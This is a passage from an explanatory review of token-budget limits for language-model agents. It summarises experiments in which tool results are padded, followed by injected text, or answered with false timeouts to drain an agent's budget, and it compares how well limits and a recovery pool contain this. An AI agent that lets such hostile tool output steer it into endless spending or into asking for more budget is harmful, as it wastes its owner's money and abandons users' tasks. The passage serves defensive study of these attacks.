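The published rule for calculating *Y* is hard to reconcile with the tests. It treats a failed training task as needing an infinite budget and tolerates about one such failure in twenty, or one in 58 for the banking tasks. But the agents completed only about half of the banking tasks in the final test, so unless they did far better in training, the rule would have produced no finite budget. The rule also needs at least 19 training tasks, and one group had only three. Anyone who wants to copy the method would have to find out how Chen and colleagues dealt with these problems.

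### Tokens used and tasks completed

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, most of them for an airline, a shop, a phone company and a bank. They compared it with an agent that followed the same plan without budgets, limits or recovery. On normal tasks, the restrictions did almost no harm overall. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76 per cent of the tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the restricted agent completed 86 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the unrestricted agent, and used slightly fewer tokens.

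They then added three attacks, each at four levels of intensity. The table gives the results for Qwen at the highest level.

| Attack | Tokens per task, without and with the limits | Tasks completed, without and with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Padding one tool result with 512 kilobytes of text | 912,800 → about 211,000 | 3 points lower with the limits |
| Adding 128 kilobytes of text after up to four tool calls | 274,700 → 212,800 | 57% → 43% |
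| Answering up to four tool calls with a false timeout | 218,300 → 207,200 | 43% → 48% |

The limits helped most against the padded result, where they cut token use by 77 per cent and the agent completed only slightly fewer tasks. Against repeated added text, they cut token use by 23 per cent, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks. False timeouts wasted so few tokens that there was little to save.

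At a rough price of $2 per million tokens, the limits saved about $140 per hundred tasks with the padded result, but three fewer tasks were completed, so the saving was about $47 for each task lost. With the repeated text, the limits saved about $12 and 14 fewer tasks were completed, a saving of less than a dollar for each task lost. In the second case, an owner would have done better without the limits if customers valued a completed task, such as a cancelled flight or a corrected bill, at more than a dollar.

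However, all three attacks stopped by themselves after one or a few attempts, and a real attacker could keep going. The added text also seems to have wasted fewer tokens than it could have. Four such texts come to roughly 130,000 tokens at four characters per token, but the unrestricted agent's use rose by only 95,000, so it can't have reread them many times. The tests therefore understate what an owner who sets no limits could lose to a persistent attacker.

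The recovery pool made a large difference to completed work. Averaged over all levels of intensity, the restricted agent completed these shares of the tasks:

| Attack | Without the recovery pool | With it | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded result | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| Added text | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Without recovery, then, the limits contained the waste mostly by giving up on the task.

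The system suits work like this, where a company handles the same kinds of request many times and can look up the outcome in a database. It would be much harder to use for research or fixing an unfamiliar software fault, because someone would have to write the plan and the completion tests in advance.

### Whether a model can judge its own remaining budget

A simpler approach would be to ask the agent how much more it needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could estimate this. They recorded each model working without a budget, then replayed the recording up to each turn and asked the same model either to give a range for how much more it would need or to say that it could no longer finish within the budget. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, searching the web, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

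In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On software repairs that succeeded, GPT-5.2 gave a range that contained the true cost 44 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Opus completed the most repairs of the three, so skill at the task didn't guarantee a good estimate. Across all the tests, skill and accuracy of estimates were only weakly related, which is a reason not to expect that better models will automatically give better estimates.

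The models were also late to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would have saved little.

Before training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly judged whether it could still finish a puzzle in 26 per cent of cases. After training, it did so in about 90 per cent. Its estimated ranges for how much it would need improved less, and contained the true amount 47 per cent of the time. With the same training, the ranges contained the true amount 79 per cent of the time for the warehouse task but never for software repairs. What a model learned on one kind of task carried over poorly to another.

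Even so, a host can save tokens by stopping a run when the model first labels the task impossible. Doing so would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had the largest savings but also the most false alarms. These figures exclude the tokens needed to query the model at every turn, so the real savings would be smaller.

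If a model's answer is that it can't finish, the host has a reason to stop early or ask the user. An answer that it needs just a little more is probably an underestimate, and hostile text may have prompted it, so the host shouldn't release any money on that basis.

### A quota as a target

An attacker who can drain a budget can stop the work that depends on it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their limits stopped all 41 attacks, but stopping the session also ends the user's task. Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence, finding that with limits and no recovery, the agent completed only 21 to 31 per cent of the attacked tasks.

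Removing the quota wouldn't make the task safe, though. The unrestricted agent's completion rate also fell, from 76 per cent to 57 under the added text and 43 under the false timeouts. An agent without a quota still stops when it reaches the provider's spending limit or the model's maximum input length, or when the user gives up, and by then it has spent more. The attacker can interrupt the work in either case, but a quota sets a known limit on how much the agent spends before it stops.

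Giving each task its own budget, as recommended earlier, confines the interruption to the task that read the hostile text. Subtask budgets limit the damage further, but only if the remaining subtasks can run without the one that failed. For example, an agent that can't look up an order can't refund it, even if it has money left for refunds.

The recovery pool is the best-tested answer so far, although the tests were easy. In one, the attacker padded only one result per task, so the tool behaved normally when the host resumed the work. Of the interrupted subtasks that the host tried to resume in that test, 81 per cent eventually succeeded. In the test with false timeouts, which could occur up to four times, 59 per cent did. A tool that misbehaves on every call could use up the recovery pool too, and the task would then fail permanently.

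Giving such a tool more money after it has used up the first budget only increases the waste. If another tool can do the same job, the host should resume the task with that one instead. Otherwise it should stop, keep the completed work and tell the user which tool was responsible. For the few tasks where an interruption would cost more than any likely bill, the owner can set a high cap and have the host alert a person well before spending reaches it.
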